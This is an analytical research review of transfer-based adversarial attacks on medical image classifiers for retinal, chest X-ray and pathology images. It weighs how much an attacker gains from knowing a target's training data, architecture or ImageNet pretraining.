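Replacing d1 with d2, which removes the shared patients but barely changes the amount of data, raised retained AUC by 14 percentage points on retinal images, 11 on chest X-rays and 30 on pathology patches. Pretraining both networks lowered retained AUC by 51 points on retinal images and 24 on chest X-rays. By these figures, access to the training images matters about a quarter as much as matched pretraining for retinal images and about half as much for chest X-rays. Access is clearly more useful to an attacker than matched pretraining only in pathology, where pretraining reduced transfer.

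The protection was also incomplete. Attacks made with a surrogate trained without images from any of the target's patients still lowered the retinal and chest AUCs to 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Any effect of cutting d2 in half has a different cause, since neither set shares patients with the target. On retinal images, the cut raised retained AUC by another 23 points, more than the change of patients had. The attacker there lacked enough images and could fix that by finding more retinal photographs from a similar source. The same cut made little difference on chest X-rays and slightly strengthened the attack on pathology patches. Half of d2 in pathology is still larger than either full half in the other two fields, so the surrogate may still have had enough data.

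Bortsova and colleagues write that the benefit of separate patients held for both architectures and both attacks, but their supplement shows an exception on retinal images. The DenseNet-121 target had an AUC of 0.45 under FGSM whether the surrogate had trained on d1 or d2, and under PGD its AUC went from 0.53 to 0.51. The whole retinal gain came from Inception-v3, whose AUC rose from 0.29 to 0.54 under FGSM and from 0.51 to 0.74 under PGD. The benefit appeared in the other ten of the twelve same-architecture comparisons. Because each training set had only one surrogate, it is impossible to tell whether DenseNet-121 gains less from private retinal data or this surrogate happened to resemble its target unusually closely.

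When the surrogate had a different architecture, a change of patients clearly weakened the attack only on retinal images.

### Small private training sets

Many hospitals have far fewer images than these halves contain. To represent such hospitals, Bortsova and colleagues trained targets on a tenth of d1 and attacked them with surrogates trained on all of d2. The attacker had about ten times as much data as the developer, but from different patients. This time they tested pretrained pairs as well as randomly initialized ones.

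The attacks barely affected the randomly initialized targets, which kept 96% to 100% of their AUC in all three fields. Pretrained targets attacked by surrogates of the same architecture kept 93% in pathology and 84% on chest X-rays, but only 15% on retinal images, where AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13. If a clinic fine-tuned ImageNet weights on 3,906 retinal photographs, keeping those photographs private would therefore give its model very little protection against an attacker who could obtain a large collection of similar ones.

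The near-perfect scores of the randomly initialized targets are weak evidence of robustness, because their AUC before any attack was only 0.61 on retinal images and 0.64 on chest X-rays. A classifier that ignored the image would have an AUC of 0.5 with or without an attack, and would therefore retain 100% of its AUC. The retinal DenseNet-121 came close to this, with an AUC of 0.58 both on clean images and under every attack. It had probably learned few of the features that the surrogate's changes disturbed. A classifier trained on the same photographs from ImageNet weights has an AUC of 0.88, so no developer would choose a randomly initialized one for its robustness.

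Pathology is a fairer test because the small randomly initialized targets were reasonably good classifiers there, with clean AUCs of 0.79 and 0.84. They still kept at least 94% of that AUC under attack, so poor clean performance can't explain all of the resistance.

Weaker classifiers are not always harder to attack. Alecci and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between networks fine-tuned to tell men from women, but poorly between networks fine-tuned to tell bikes from motorbikes, even though the second task was easier and the networks were almost perfect at it. The networks differed in both task and accuracy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weakness. It suggests, though, that a convincing test of the effect of private data should compare targets with similar performance on clean images.

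### The missing comparison

Bortsova and colleagues tried large, separate training sets only with randomly initialized networks. The table lists the retained AUC from their same-architecture tests, ordered to show the effect of removing the shared patients and then of shrinking the target's training set.

| Starting weights | Images | Target d1, surrogate d1 | Target d1, surrogate d2 | Target a tenth of d1, surrogate d2 |
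|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Retina | 51% | 65% | 99% |
| Random | Chest | 64% | 75% | 99% |
| Random | Pathology | 47% | 77% | 96% |
| ImageNet | Retina | 0% | Not tested | 15% |
| ImageNet | Chest | 40% | Not tested | 84% |
| ImageNet | Pathology | 70% | Not tested | 93% |

For pretrained chest classifiers, retained AUC rises from 40% to 84% when the surrogate loses access to the target's patients and the target loses nine tenths of its own training images. Because both changed, the rise alone doesn't show how much private data protects these classifiers. In the randomly initialized chest networks, removing the shared patients accounted for only 11 of the 35 points gained, and shrinking the target's training set accounted for the rest.

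The untested chest figure could plausibly lie almost anywhere between the two known ones. In the random networks, removing the shared patients produced between 29% and 61% of the total gain, depending on the field. If the pretrained chest networks followed the same pattern, a target with a large private dataset would retain about 53% to 67%, which is an AUC of roughly 0.41 to 0.52, no better than guessing or worse. If removing the shared patients produced the whole gain, the AUC would be about 0.66. Pretrained networks may not follow the random networks' pattern, since they start with features in common whatever images they are later trained on.

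The retinal results give this case less support. Even with separate patients and a smaller training set for the target, the pretrained networks kept only 15%, so a large private dataset would probably not protect them much either. That inference fails if a smaller training set makes a pretrained target easier to fool, because the smaller set would then have offset some of the protection from using separate patients. The attack was also strong enough to push the AUC to 0.00 when the networks shared patients, so a smaller perturbation budget might reveal some benefit from private images.

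The results cover a developer who has tens of thousands of private scans and starts from random weights, and one who has only a few thousand images (about 15,000 in pathology) and starts from ImageNet weights. They don't cover a developer who has tens of thousands of private scans and starts from ImageNet weights. This gap matters because a developer with that much data may well use ImageNet weights anyway.

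Filling the gap should take little work, because Bortsova and colleagues released all their trained models. These include networks trained from pretrained weights on d1, for the pretraining experiment, and on d2, for the small-target experiment. Someone would only need to compute attacks on the d2 networks and test them on the d1 networks. Repeating the training with several random seeds would make the answer more reliable.

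### Evidence from outside medicine

The closest available evidence is the study of 60 deepfake detectors by Mamede and colleagues, because all of those networks were pretrained. In matched comparisons like those for pretraining, sharing a training set raised the attack's success rate by 3.2 percentage points under AutoAttack, about a third of the effect of shared pretraining. Under the attack designed to survive small rotations and shifts, it raised the rate by 19.0 points, compared with 21.3 for shared pretraining. Sharing training data can therefore make attacks much more successful even between pretrained networks, at least for some attacks.

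However, detectors with different training sets had learned to spot different types of fake. One set contained swapped faces, for example, and another contained entirely synthetic faces. By contrast, d1 and d2 contain the same type of image from different patients. The 19-point effect may therefore come mostly from sharing a type of fake, and a hospital that keeps its scans private does not hide what type of scan they are.

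Mamede and colleagues also looked at attackers who have several surrogates. They excluded every surrogate that had the target's architecture or had trained on its complete set of manipulated images. They counted an image as a success if any remaining surrogate, using either attack, produced a version that fooled the target. Attackers succeeded on an average of 64.5% of images, compared with an average of 7.2% or 19.5%, depending on the attack, for a single available surrogate. The 64.5% is an upper limit, because an attacker who gets no feedback from the target can't know which version to submit. Even so, weak transfer from one surrogate is poor evidence that a private dataset has made a classifier safe.

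Alecci and colleagues built each of their datasets twice, once from Bing image searches and once from Google, and fine-tuned networks on each version. They conclude that using a different source can weaken an attack. However, their statistical test compared Bing-trained surrogates attacking Google-trained targets with the reverse. The source differed between surrogate and target in both groups, so the test shows that the direction of the attack matters but gives little evidence of what an attacker gains from having images from the target's source.

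A private dataset can also leak in part. In federated learning, many data holders train one network together without pooling their images, so each knows a small share of the training data. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2023) simulated this by dividing CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday pictures, among 100 participants. Attacks made with a surrogate trained on only seven participants' images transferred to the shared network 80% of the time. In a separate test, a surrogate trained on the whole collection reached 72%, so having more of the target's images did not necessarily help. The participants' images were random samples from one collection, and a surrogate trained on similar pictures from outside it might have done as well. If so, the type of image mattered, and keeping the exact training images secret would have given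 little protection.

A theoretical result supports the same conclusion. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studies participants who receive the same initial model and then train on their own data. It derives a limit on how much an altered image's loss can differ between the attacker's network and the victim's. The limit shrinks as the class proportions in the two datasets become more alike, and it does not depend on which individual images they contain. For two networks that started from the same weights and trained on d1 and d2, which should have nearly the same class proportions, the formula would predict almost complete transfer. Real training departs from the derivation's assumptions, and nobody has tested this prediction on medical images.

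Keeping training data private may make an attack's outcome harder to predict more than it makes the attack fail. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues that small changes in the training data or procedure make it practically impossible to predict whether a particular altered image will fool a particular target. The AUC figures don't show this uncertainty because they average over thousands of images. An attacker trying to change one patient's diagnosis has one image to submit and, without the target's training data, little way of knowing whether it will work.

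## The case that no single factor ranks first

In the 2021 comparison, starting both networks from ImageNet weights made attacks on retinal images far more damaging but made attacks on pathology slides weaker. The effect of a shared architecture also varied across the three medical fields. If these differences are real, no general ranking of the factors exists, and developers would have to measure the effects on their own task and network.

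### Pathology reverses the effect of pretraining

Bortsova and colleagues ran the same pretraining experiment on pathology patches as on retinal images and chest X-rays. On clean patches, the pretrained and randomly initialized networks had the same average AUC, 0.87. When target and surrogate had the same architecture, attacks lowered the AUC to 0.41 for randomly initialized pairs but only to 0.61 for pretrained pairs. When the architectures differed, the gap was much smaller, with AUCs of 0.71 and 0.75 respectively.

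The supplement lists eight comparisons between pretrained and randomly initialized pairs with the same target architecture, surrogate architecture and attack. The pretrained pair had the higher AUC in seven, and the eighth was a tie. The gaps were 0.13 to 0.28 when the architectures matched and at most 0.06 when they differed. The reversal is therefore nearly as consistent as the opposite result in the other two fields, although it also depends on one pair of networks for each architecture and type of starting weights. Random damage to the patches can't explain why the randomly initialized pairs did so badly, because shuffled noise left their average AUC at 0.87 at every budget up to ε = 0.06, three times the budget used in the main experiments.

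The difference between pretrained and randomly initialized targets changed direction again in the test of small private training sets. Pretrained pathology targets retained slightly less of their AUC than random ones, 93% against 96% when the surrogate had the same architecture and 96% against 98% when it had a different one. Most of this difference came from Inception-v3. With same-architecture surrogates, the gap was 7 to 9 points for Inception-v3 and 1 to 3 points for DenseNet-121. When the surrogate was an Inception-v3, pretrained DenseNet-121 targets retained slightly more of their AUC than random ones.

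This second reversal fits poorly with the idea that transfer grows with the benefit of pretraining. On the small pathology set, pretraining made the targets slightly more vulnerable even though it lowered the clean AUC from 0.81 to 0.79. But a difference of two or three points between single training runs is weak evidence, and the surrogates here had also trained on different patients.

### The effect of a shared architecture

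An attack loses some of its strength in all three fields when the attacker picks the wrong architecture. The table shows retained AUC when both networks were trained on the same images.

| Starting weights of both networks | Architectures | Retina | Chest | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Same | 51% | 64% | 47% |
| Random | Different | 64% | 86% | 82% |
| ImageNet | Same | 0% | 40% | 70% |
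| ImageNet | Different | 25% | 65% | 86% |

The supplement by Bortsova and colleagues provides data for comparing the two kinds of surrogate in 24 situations, one for each combination of field, starting weights, target architecture and attack. The surrogate with the target's own architecture did more damage in all 24, by 6 to 42 points of retained AUC. Each architecture appears equally often as target and as surrogate in both averages, so the effect can't simply come from one architecture being a weaker target or a better surrogate.

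The size of the effect is less consistent. Among random pairs, changing the architecture reduced the attacker's success most in pathology (35 points) and least on retinal images (13 points). Among pretrained pairs, the reduction was smallest in pathology (16 points) and was 25 points in each of the other two fields.

The attack and the perturbation budget also matter. For a randomly initialized Inception-v3 that reads retinal images, the AUC under PGD at ε = 0.02 was 0.51 with an Inception-v3 surrogate and 0.61 with a DenseNet-121 surrogate. At ε = 0.06, the AUCs were 0.07 and 0.49, so the benefit of knowing the architecture roughly quadrupled. Under FGSM, the AUCs were 0.29 and 0.52 at the smaller budget but 0.30 and 0.28 at the larger one, so the benefit disappeared. An experiment at a single budget can therefore be misleading about how much architecture matters, even for one network and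 one task.

### A COVID-19 study that cannot settle the question

Akhtom, Singh and Chew (2024) appear to offer a second medical test of architecture in *Unveiling Hidden Variables in Adversarial Attack Transferability on Pre-Trained Models*. They fine-tuned a ResNet50 and an EfficientNet-B0 to tell X-rays of COVID-19 patients from normal ones, using 5,259 images. They then computed FGSM and PGD attacks on the ResNet50 and tested both networks on the altered images. Under FGSM at ε = 0.05, accuracy was 68.4% for the ResNet50 and 50.1% for the EfficientNet-B0. They concluded that ResNet50 is the more robust architecture.

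The design doesn't support a comparison of matched and unmatched architectures. Akhtom and colleagues tested the ResNet50 against attacks computed on that same network, so there was no separate surrogate with the same architecture. They did not compute attacks on the EfficientNet-B0, report either network's accuracy on clean images, or include randomly initialized networks.

The errors also look unlike those of a successful attack. At ε = 0.1, the EfficientNet-B0 labelled every image as COVID-19, including all 2,631 that did show it. An attack that pushes predictions away from the correct label should have changed many of those labels to "normal". The network would be expected to give one constant answer, and so score 50%, if the alterations had made the images unreadable to it. A control with shuffled noise, like the one in the 2021 study, could have tested this.

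The differences between architectures in the seven-network comparison by Curl and colleagues also can't be taken as differences in transfer. Among convolutional networks, the reported success rates were highest against Inception-v3 (81% to 82%) and lowest against ResNet50 (72% to 74%). However, average success between different convolutional networks rose only from 75.5% to 79.0% while the budget grew sixteenfold. Curl and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success, and the networks had never learned the medical labels, so most of the images were probably misclassified before the attack.

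### Some architectures are better surrogates than others

Comparing only same-architecture and different-architecture surrogates, as this report has done so far, hides differences between particular networks, which were inconsistent in the 2021 study. With random starting weights and a surrogate of the same architecture, Inception-v3 was the more vulnerable target on retinal images and chest X-rays, while DenseNet-121 was more vulnerable in pathology. On chest X-rays, the difference nearly vanished when both networks were pretrained. Bortsova and colleagues also compared their results with an earlier study of 18 ImageNet classifiers, in which DenseNet-121 resisted attacks from Inception-v3 better than the reverse. Their own retinal results showed a slight difference in the opposite direction. They concluded that it is difficult to call either architecture inherently more robust.

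Differences between convolutional networks and transformers seem to be larger, and they seem to depend on which network is the source of the attack and which is the target. Li, Domico and colleagues (2023), in *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains*, took six networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new classifier on top of each, using everyday pictures. They computed PGD attacks on every network and tested them on the other five. They then scored each network on how well its attacks worked on the others and on how well the others' attacks worked on it. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, the pure transformer scored 0.88 as a source of attacks and 0.30 as a target. The two ResNets averaged 0.59 as sources and 0.96 as targets.

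An attacker with a transformer surrogate may therefore do well against a convolutional target despite the mismatch, while an attacker with a convolutional surrogate may do badly against a transformer target. This pattern was much weaker on STL-10, a dataset drawn from ImageNet, so even the direction of the architecture effect may depend partly on the task.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* reports a recent medical example of weak transfer from a convolutional network to a transformer. The target was a Swin-Tiny transformer that detects malaria in microscope images. The simulated attacker had the clinical dataset but used MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, as the surrogate. PGD reduced the surrogate's accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.03, but the transformer still had an accuracy of 82% at ε = 0.1. In this experiment, access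 to the clinical data helped the attacker little when the surrogate's architecture differed from the target's.

Such a result could also mean that the transformer is hard to attack by any route. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, gave the attacker full access to networks that distinguish three types of kidney cancer. At the strongest of their three main settings, PGD lowered a ResNet's AUC from 0.960 to 0.429, but a transformer's only from 0.958 to 0.827. The attack used no surrogate, so a mismatch between surrogate and target cannot explain the difference. Mamede and colleagues warn that weak transfer may instead come from a poorly matched pair, and so be little evidence of the target's robustness. Separating the two explanations requires testing surrogates of both kinds against targets of both kinds.

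Robustness to direct attack varies less among convolutional networks. In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) fine-tuned seven convolutional architectures from ImageNet weights and computed a universal perturbation on each. On skin images, the perturbations changed 83% to 95% of the predictions of the network they were built on. They concluded that vulnerability depended very little on architecture. They did not test whether a perturbation built on one architecture fooled another, so their result is compatible with the large architecture effects in the other 2021 study.

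A mismatch does not always protect a pathology classifier either. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, studied large networks pretrained on pathology images, each with a simple classifier added on top. They computed one fixed pattern on the transformer UNI2-h and added it to the images given to other networks. The pattern reduced the accuracy of Virchow2, another transformer, from 97.2% to 25.5%. On images of lung and colon tissue, it also reduced the accuracy of two convolutional networks, KimiaNet from 92.8% to 46.9% and CSCO from 83.1% to 20.0%.

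Those drops are much larger than the ones Bortsova and colleagues saw between architectures in pathology, but the attack was also much stronger. Its limit was 20 intensity levels, presumably out of 255, which is about eight times the 2021 budget. It also used techniques designed to improve transfer, such as randomly masking parts of the pattern during optimization. When Wang, Yang and colleagues used plain FGSM instead, Virchow2 kept an accuracy of 70.5%. The pathology networks in the 2021 study may therefore resist only simple attacks with a small budget.

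### Two questions about pretraining

The pathology reversal is easier to understand if we separate whether pretraining makes a classifier easier to attack from whether knowing that the developer used pretraining helps an attacker. Comparing pretrained pairs with random pairs mixes these two questions because it changes both the target and the surrogate.

The mixed pairs, in which only one network is pretrained, show the effect of changing one network's starting weights at a time. On retinal images, the target retains 51% of its AUC when it and the attacker's network have the same architecture and both start from random weights. It retains 85% when only the target starts from ImageNet weights, and 0% when both networks do. The corresponding figures are 64%, 71% and 40% for chest X-rays, and 47%, 82% and 70% for pathology images.

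In all three fields, pretraining made the target harder to attack as long as the attacker kept the random surrogate. The benefit was almost the same on retinal images (34 points) and in pathology (35 points). But by switching to a pretrained surrogate, the attacker gained 85 points on retinal images, 31 on chest X-rays and only 12 in pathology. The gain in pathology was about a third of what the attacker had lost, so pretraining left the developer better off there.

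When the surrogate and target had different architectures, switching to a pretrained surrogate strengthened the attack by 67 points on retinal images and 11 on chest X-rays, but made no difference in pathology. Chest X-rays are also an exception to the pattern above, because a pretrained target was easier to attack than a randomly initialized one even when the surrogate was randomly initialized and had the other architecture. The pretrained target retained 76% of its AUC, compared with 86% for the randomly initialized one.

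Knowing the starting weights can therefore help an attacker even where pretraining protects the target, but the evidence for this in pathology comes from only one architecture. Against a pretrained DenseNet-121, a pretrained surrogate of the same architecture lowered retained AUC by 24 points more than a randomly initialized one, under both attacks. For Inception-v3, the choice of surrogate changed the result by at most one point.

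These figures measure the value of having the right surrogate, which is more than the value of being told which one is right, because an attacker can guess. On retinal images, an attacker who uses a randomly initialized surrogate against a pretrained target of the same architecture loses 85 points, while the opposite mistake loses 23. On chest X-rays, the losses are 31 and 19 points. In both cases, an attacker who knew nothing about the target would do better to guess that it was pretrained, even if the two possibilities were equally likely. In pathology, where the losses are 12 and 22 points, the opposite guess would be slightly safer, though the popularity of ImageNet weights could outweigh that.

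### What each kind of knowledge is worth

The table below shows how many points of retained AUC an attacker gains by getting one factor right while all else stays the same. The figures are differences between rounded percentages in the tables published by Bortsova and colleagues, so each could be off by a point. In the rows for starting weights and architecture, both networks were trained on the same images.

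| Target's starting weights | What the attacker gets right | Other conditions | Retina | Chest | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Type of starting weights | Same architecture | 85 | 31 | 12 |
| ImageNet | Type of starting weights | Different architecture | 67 | 11 | 0 |
| ImageNet | Architecture | Matched initialization | 25 | 25 | 16 |
| ImageNet | Architecture | Unmatched initialization | 7 | 5 | 4 |
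| ImageNet | Training images | Any | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Random | Type of starting weights | Same architecture | 23 | 19 | 22 |
| Random | Type of starting weights | Different architecture | 19 | 0 | −2 |
| Random | Architecture | Matched initialization | 13 | 22 | 35 |
| Random | Architecture | Unmatched initialization | 9 | 3 | 11 |
| Random | Training images | Same architecture, matched initialization | 14 | 11 | 30 |
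| Random | Training images | Different architecture, matched initialization | 13 | 1 | 3 |

These comparisons vary one factor for an attacker who has all the others right. Starting weights matter over three times as much as architecture against a pretrained retinal classifier, but only slightly more against a pretrained chest classifier and slightly less against a pretrained pathology classifier. Against randomly initialized targets, starting weights matter most for retinal images, while architecture matters most for chest X-rays and pathology. Access to the training images never ranks first, but in pathology it adds 30 points, not far behind architecture.

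Several of these rankings depend on small gaps. Retraining the networks with new random seeds could easily reverse a difference such as 16 against 12 points, but is very unlikely to reverse the retinal gap of 85 against 25. The better evidence against a universal ranking is that knowing a target is pretrained is worth 85 points in one field and 12 in another, with the same architectures, attacks and perturbation budget.

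### Why the values cannot be added

Adding the rows underestimates how much an attacker gains by matching both the target's starting weights and its architecture. For pretrained retinal targets, matching only the starting weights lowers retained AUC by 67 points and matching only the architecture lowers it by 7, for a sum of 74. Matching both lowers it by 92 points, from 92% to 0%. On chest X-rays, the sum is 16 points and matching both gains 36. In pathology, the sum is 4 points and matching both gains 16.

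Adding the larger figures instead overstates the combined effect. The values of 85 and 25 points for retinal images each apply only when the attacker already has the other factor right, so their sum of 110 counts the benefit of the combination twice. The sum is also impossible, because a target cannot lose more than 100% of its AUC.

The combination also matters for randomly initialized targets. On chest X-rays, matching the target's type of starting weights adds 0 points and matching its architecture adds 3, but matching both adds 22. Randomly initialized networks never share actual starting weights in this experiment, so the two factors can reinforce each other even when the networks don't load the same weight file.

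For DenseNet-121 targets, matching the surrogate's architecture had little benefit unless the initialization also matched. When the surrogate had the other type of starting weights, an Inception-v3 surrogate did more damage than a DenseNet-121 surrogate in 10 of 12 comparisons across the three fields. An attacker who got the architecture right but the initialization wrong would therefore usually have done better with Inception-v3.

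The figures for training images come only from randomly initialized targets. Putting them in the same column as the pretrained results would assume that private data protects both kinds of target equally. The other rows give good reason to doubt this. On retinal images, using the right type of starting weights gains the attacker 23 points against a randomly initialized target and 85 against a pretrained one. In pathology, using the right architecture gains 35 points against a randomly initialized target and 16 against a pretrained one. The value of the training images could differ just as much between the two kinds of target, in either direction.

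### Does the pattern hold outside medicine?

Studies of other kinds of images also give different rankings. In the deepfake study, whether architecture or pretraining ranked higher depended on the attack. Mamede and colleagues suggest that their two attacks exploit different similarities between networks, which would mean that a ranking depends on the attack as much as on the task.

*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) offers stronger evidence for ranking pretraining first, but it doesn't show that pretraining matters more than architecture. It studies networks fine-tuned from public backbones, the pretrained parts that developers download and build on. After more than 20,000 transfer comparisons, it concludes that having the backbone's weights is as useful to an attacker as knowing everything else about how the developer trained the target. A file of backbone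 weights also reveals most of the architecture, so this attacker has the same combination of pretraining and architecture that was so effective on retinal images.

The least controlled but most realistic test used commercial services. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) sent altered images to image classifiers run by Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They built surrogates from several ResNets, with and without ImageNet pretraining, and estimated the effect of each choice with a regression. For pictures of objects, using a pretrained surrogate lowered the services' error rate by 1.8 percentage points, but the share of images that they gave the same wrong label as the surrogate rose by 2.0 points. In a second task, telling men from women, pretraining raised the error rate by 1.9 points on photographs of women and 1.3 points on photographs of men.

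These effects are far smaller than those in the medical study, possibly because the services' own networks had little in common with any of the surrogates. Mao and colleagues also retrained only the surrogates' last layer for the object task but the whole network for the gender task, which could have caused the change of sign. In a separate comparison of Inception, VGG and ResNet surrogates, they found that no architecture consistently transferred best to the services.

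## Whether shared weights, retained features or weaker targets explain the effect

Attacks made on one pretrained retinal classifier reduced the AUC of a pretrained target with the same architecture to zero. Pretraining both networks changes several things that could explain this result. The two networks start from identical weights, both may keep visual features learned from ImageNet, and the pretrained target may be more vulnerable to attack.

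If identical starting weights are the cause, fine-tuning must leave both networks near those weights, and therefore near each other. Pretraining should then increase transfer only between networks of the same architecture, since an Inception-v3 cannot load a DenseNet-121's weights. Adversarial examples should also transfer better between two randomly initialized networks if both start from the same random weights.

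If retained features explain the effect, pretraining should increase transfer even between different architectures, but only when both networks are pretrained. Networks that have learned from ImageNet may respond to similar edges, colours and textures whatever their architecture, so an attack that disturbs those responses in the surrogate should also disturb them in the target.

If pretraining makes targets weaker, the surrogate's starting weights should matter little. A pretrained target should lose more AUC than a randomly initialized target when attacked from any surrogate, even one that was randomly initialized.

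Bortsova and colleagues suggested both identical weights and retained features as explanations. They argued that identical weights are probably not the only cause, because pretraining also increased transfer between different architectures on retinal images and chest X-rays.

### Why nearby decision boundaries help an attack

Both of their suggestions rely on an argument about decision boundaries. A classifier's decision boundary is the set of points in image space where its answer changes. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how far apart two models' boundaries are by moving an image in a fixed direction and recording the distance at which each model's answer changed. For most pairs of models, the gap between these distances was smaller than the distance from the image to the first boundary.

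In one test of two neural networks on handwritten digits, the attack had to move an image 1.64 units on average to cross the surrogate's decision boundary. The average gap between the two networks' boundaries was 0.32 units, so a move of about 1.96 units would typically cross both. The attack could move the image up to 5 units, more than twice that distance.

In these terms, identical weights and retained features would both narrow the gap between the surrogate's boundary and the target's. A weaker target's boundary would be closer to the image, whatever surrogate the attacker used. Tramèr and colleagues also showed that weakness alone does not guarantee transfer. They built a variant of the digit task on which attacks failed to transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, although both were vulnerable to direct attack.

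Even when attacks transfer, two networks may share only a few of their weaknesses. For a pair of convolutional networks, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 15 independent directions in which changing the input fooled the surrogate. About two of these also fooled the target. They did not compare pretrained with randomly initialized networks, so Bortsova and colleagues are inferring that pretraining brings decision boundaries closer together.

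### What fine-tuning leaves unchanged

Two studies provide more direct evidence on whether pretrained networks stay alike. Raghu and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-50 networks on medical images and compared their internal responses, using a score based on how well combinations of one network's responses correlate with combinations of the other's. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, used a different score to make the same comparison between ResNet-50 networks trained on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Higher values mean greater similarity on both scores, but values from one can't be compared with values from the other.

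| Part of the network | Raghu: both pretrained | Raghu: both random | Neyshabur: both pretrained | Neyshabur: one pretrained | Neyshabur: both random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Block 1 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Block 2 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Block 3 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Block 4 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

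Raghu and colleagues found that two pretrained networks were more alike than two randomly initialized ones at every depth, but the difference in similarity was 0.22 in the first layer and only 0.04 in the last block. Fine-tuning therefore changes much of the upper network and leaves the early layers, which detect simple patterns, closer to their ImageNet state.

However, similar early layers do not prove that the networks reuse useful features. Raghu and colleagues found that the lowest layers of large networks change little during training, even when the networks start from random weights. These networks have far more weights than the medical task requires, so they can learn it without changing all of them.

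Neyshabur and colleagues also tested whether starting from identical weights is enough for two networks to end training in the same basin, a region of weight values that all work well. They blended the weights of two trained networks in varying proportions and measured the performance of each blend. Blends of two networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights generally performed as well as the originals, which suggests that both were in the same basin. Blends of two randomly initialized networks performed much worse, even when both had started from the same random weights. Shared starting weights therefore seem to keep networks in the same basin only if those weights are already good, which counts against the simplest version of the identical-weights explanation. Neyshabur and colleagues did not measure whether attacks transferred between the networks.

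Fine-tuning on chest X-rays moved the networks' weights considerably. Neyshabur and colleagues measured a distance of 237 between a fine-tuned network's weights and its ImageNet starting point, and 200 between two fine-tuned networks. If both had moved 237 in unrelated directions, they would have ended up about 336 apart, so they must have moved partly in the same direction, probably because they were learning from the same X-rays. Two networks trained from random weights ended up 255 apart, only a little further than the pretrained pair. On clip art, the pretrained pair ended up 178 apart and the random pair 822. A shared starting point therefore did much less to keep weights close on X-rays than on clip art, which is more like the images in ImageNet.

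*Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations* (2019) found that fine-tuned weights stay close to their pretrained values even on datasets unlike the original one. But *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that language models fine-tuned from the same weights may settle in different loss basins. If image classifiers sometimes do this too, a study's single pair of pretrained networks could by chance be unusually similar or dissimilar.

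### All four combinations of starting weights

The 2021 study's mixed pairs, in which only one network was pretrained, are the best available test of the three explanations. The table compares their retained AUC with that of the matched pairs.

| Images | Architectures | Both pretrained | Both random | Only surrogate pretrained | Only target pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Same | 0% | 51% | 74% | 85% |
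| Retina | Different | 25% | 64% | 83% | 92% |
| Chest | Same | 40% | 64% | 83% | 71% |
| Chest | Different | 65% | 86% | 86% | 76% |
| Pathology | Same | 70% | 47% | 69% | 82% |
| Pathology | Different | 86% | 82% | 80% | 86% |

One of the results behind these averages appears to be a misprint. For a randomly initialized chest DenseNet-121 attacked with FGSM examples made on a pretrained one, the supplement by Bortsova and colleagues lists an AUC of "0.8 (91%)". The clean AUC was 0.75, and 91% of that is 0.68. The published average for these pairs, 0.63, can also be reproduced with 0.68 but not with 0.8.

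The four combinations allow separate estimates of two effects, which the next table gives in points of retained AUC. The effect of matching is the average for the two mixed pairs minus the average for the two matched pairs. The effect of a pretrained target is the average for random targets minus the average for pretrained ones. A positive number means more damage. Bortsova and colleagues did not report these figures. They are calculated from rounded percentages, so each could be off by about a point.

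| Images | Architectures | Matched initialization | Pretrained target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Same | 54 | 20 |
| Retina | Different | 43 | 15 |
| Chest | Same | 25 | 18 |
| Chest | Different | 5.5 | 15.5 |
| Pathology | Same | 17 | −18 |
| Pathology | Different | −1 | −5 |

On retinal images, matching is clearly the larger effect, and the figures for pretrained targets are misleading. With different architectures, the 15-point figure is the average of two opposite results. Pretraining the target made it 58 points more vulnerable when the surrogate was also pretrained (from 83% to 25%) but 28 points less vulnerable when the surrogate was random (from 64% to 92%). If pretraining had simply made the retinal classifier weaker, it would have done worse in both cases.

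Retained features explain the retinal results better, including the large increase in transfer between different pretrained architectures. They may also explain why transfer was lower between a pretrained and a random network than between two random networks. Raghu and colleagues found that, in the upper layers of large networks, two random networks resembled each other more than a pretrained network resembled a random one. If ImageNet features make pretrained networks respond alike, they could also make them respond differently from networks that never learned those features.

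Identical starting weights may add to the effect. Using a surrogate with the target's architecture gained the attacker 25 points when both retinal networks were pretrained and 13 when both were randomly initialised. Both pairs share the same layers, but only the pretrained pair starts from identical weights, so the extra 12 points are a rough estimate of what those weights contribute. The true figure could be higher, because the target's retained AUC had already reached 0% and could fall no further. The same calculation gives 3 points on chest X-rays and −19 in pathology, so there is little sign that identical weights matter much outside the retinal data.

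### The chest result with different architectures

The chest X-ray results support the weaker-target explanation most strongly when the surrogate and target have different architectures. In that setting, using a pretrained target accounts for about 15 points of the effect, while matching the surrogate to the target accounts for only about 5. The pretrained target did worse against attacks from either kind of surrogate.

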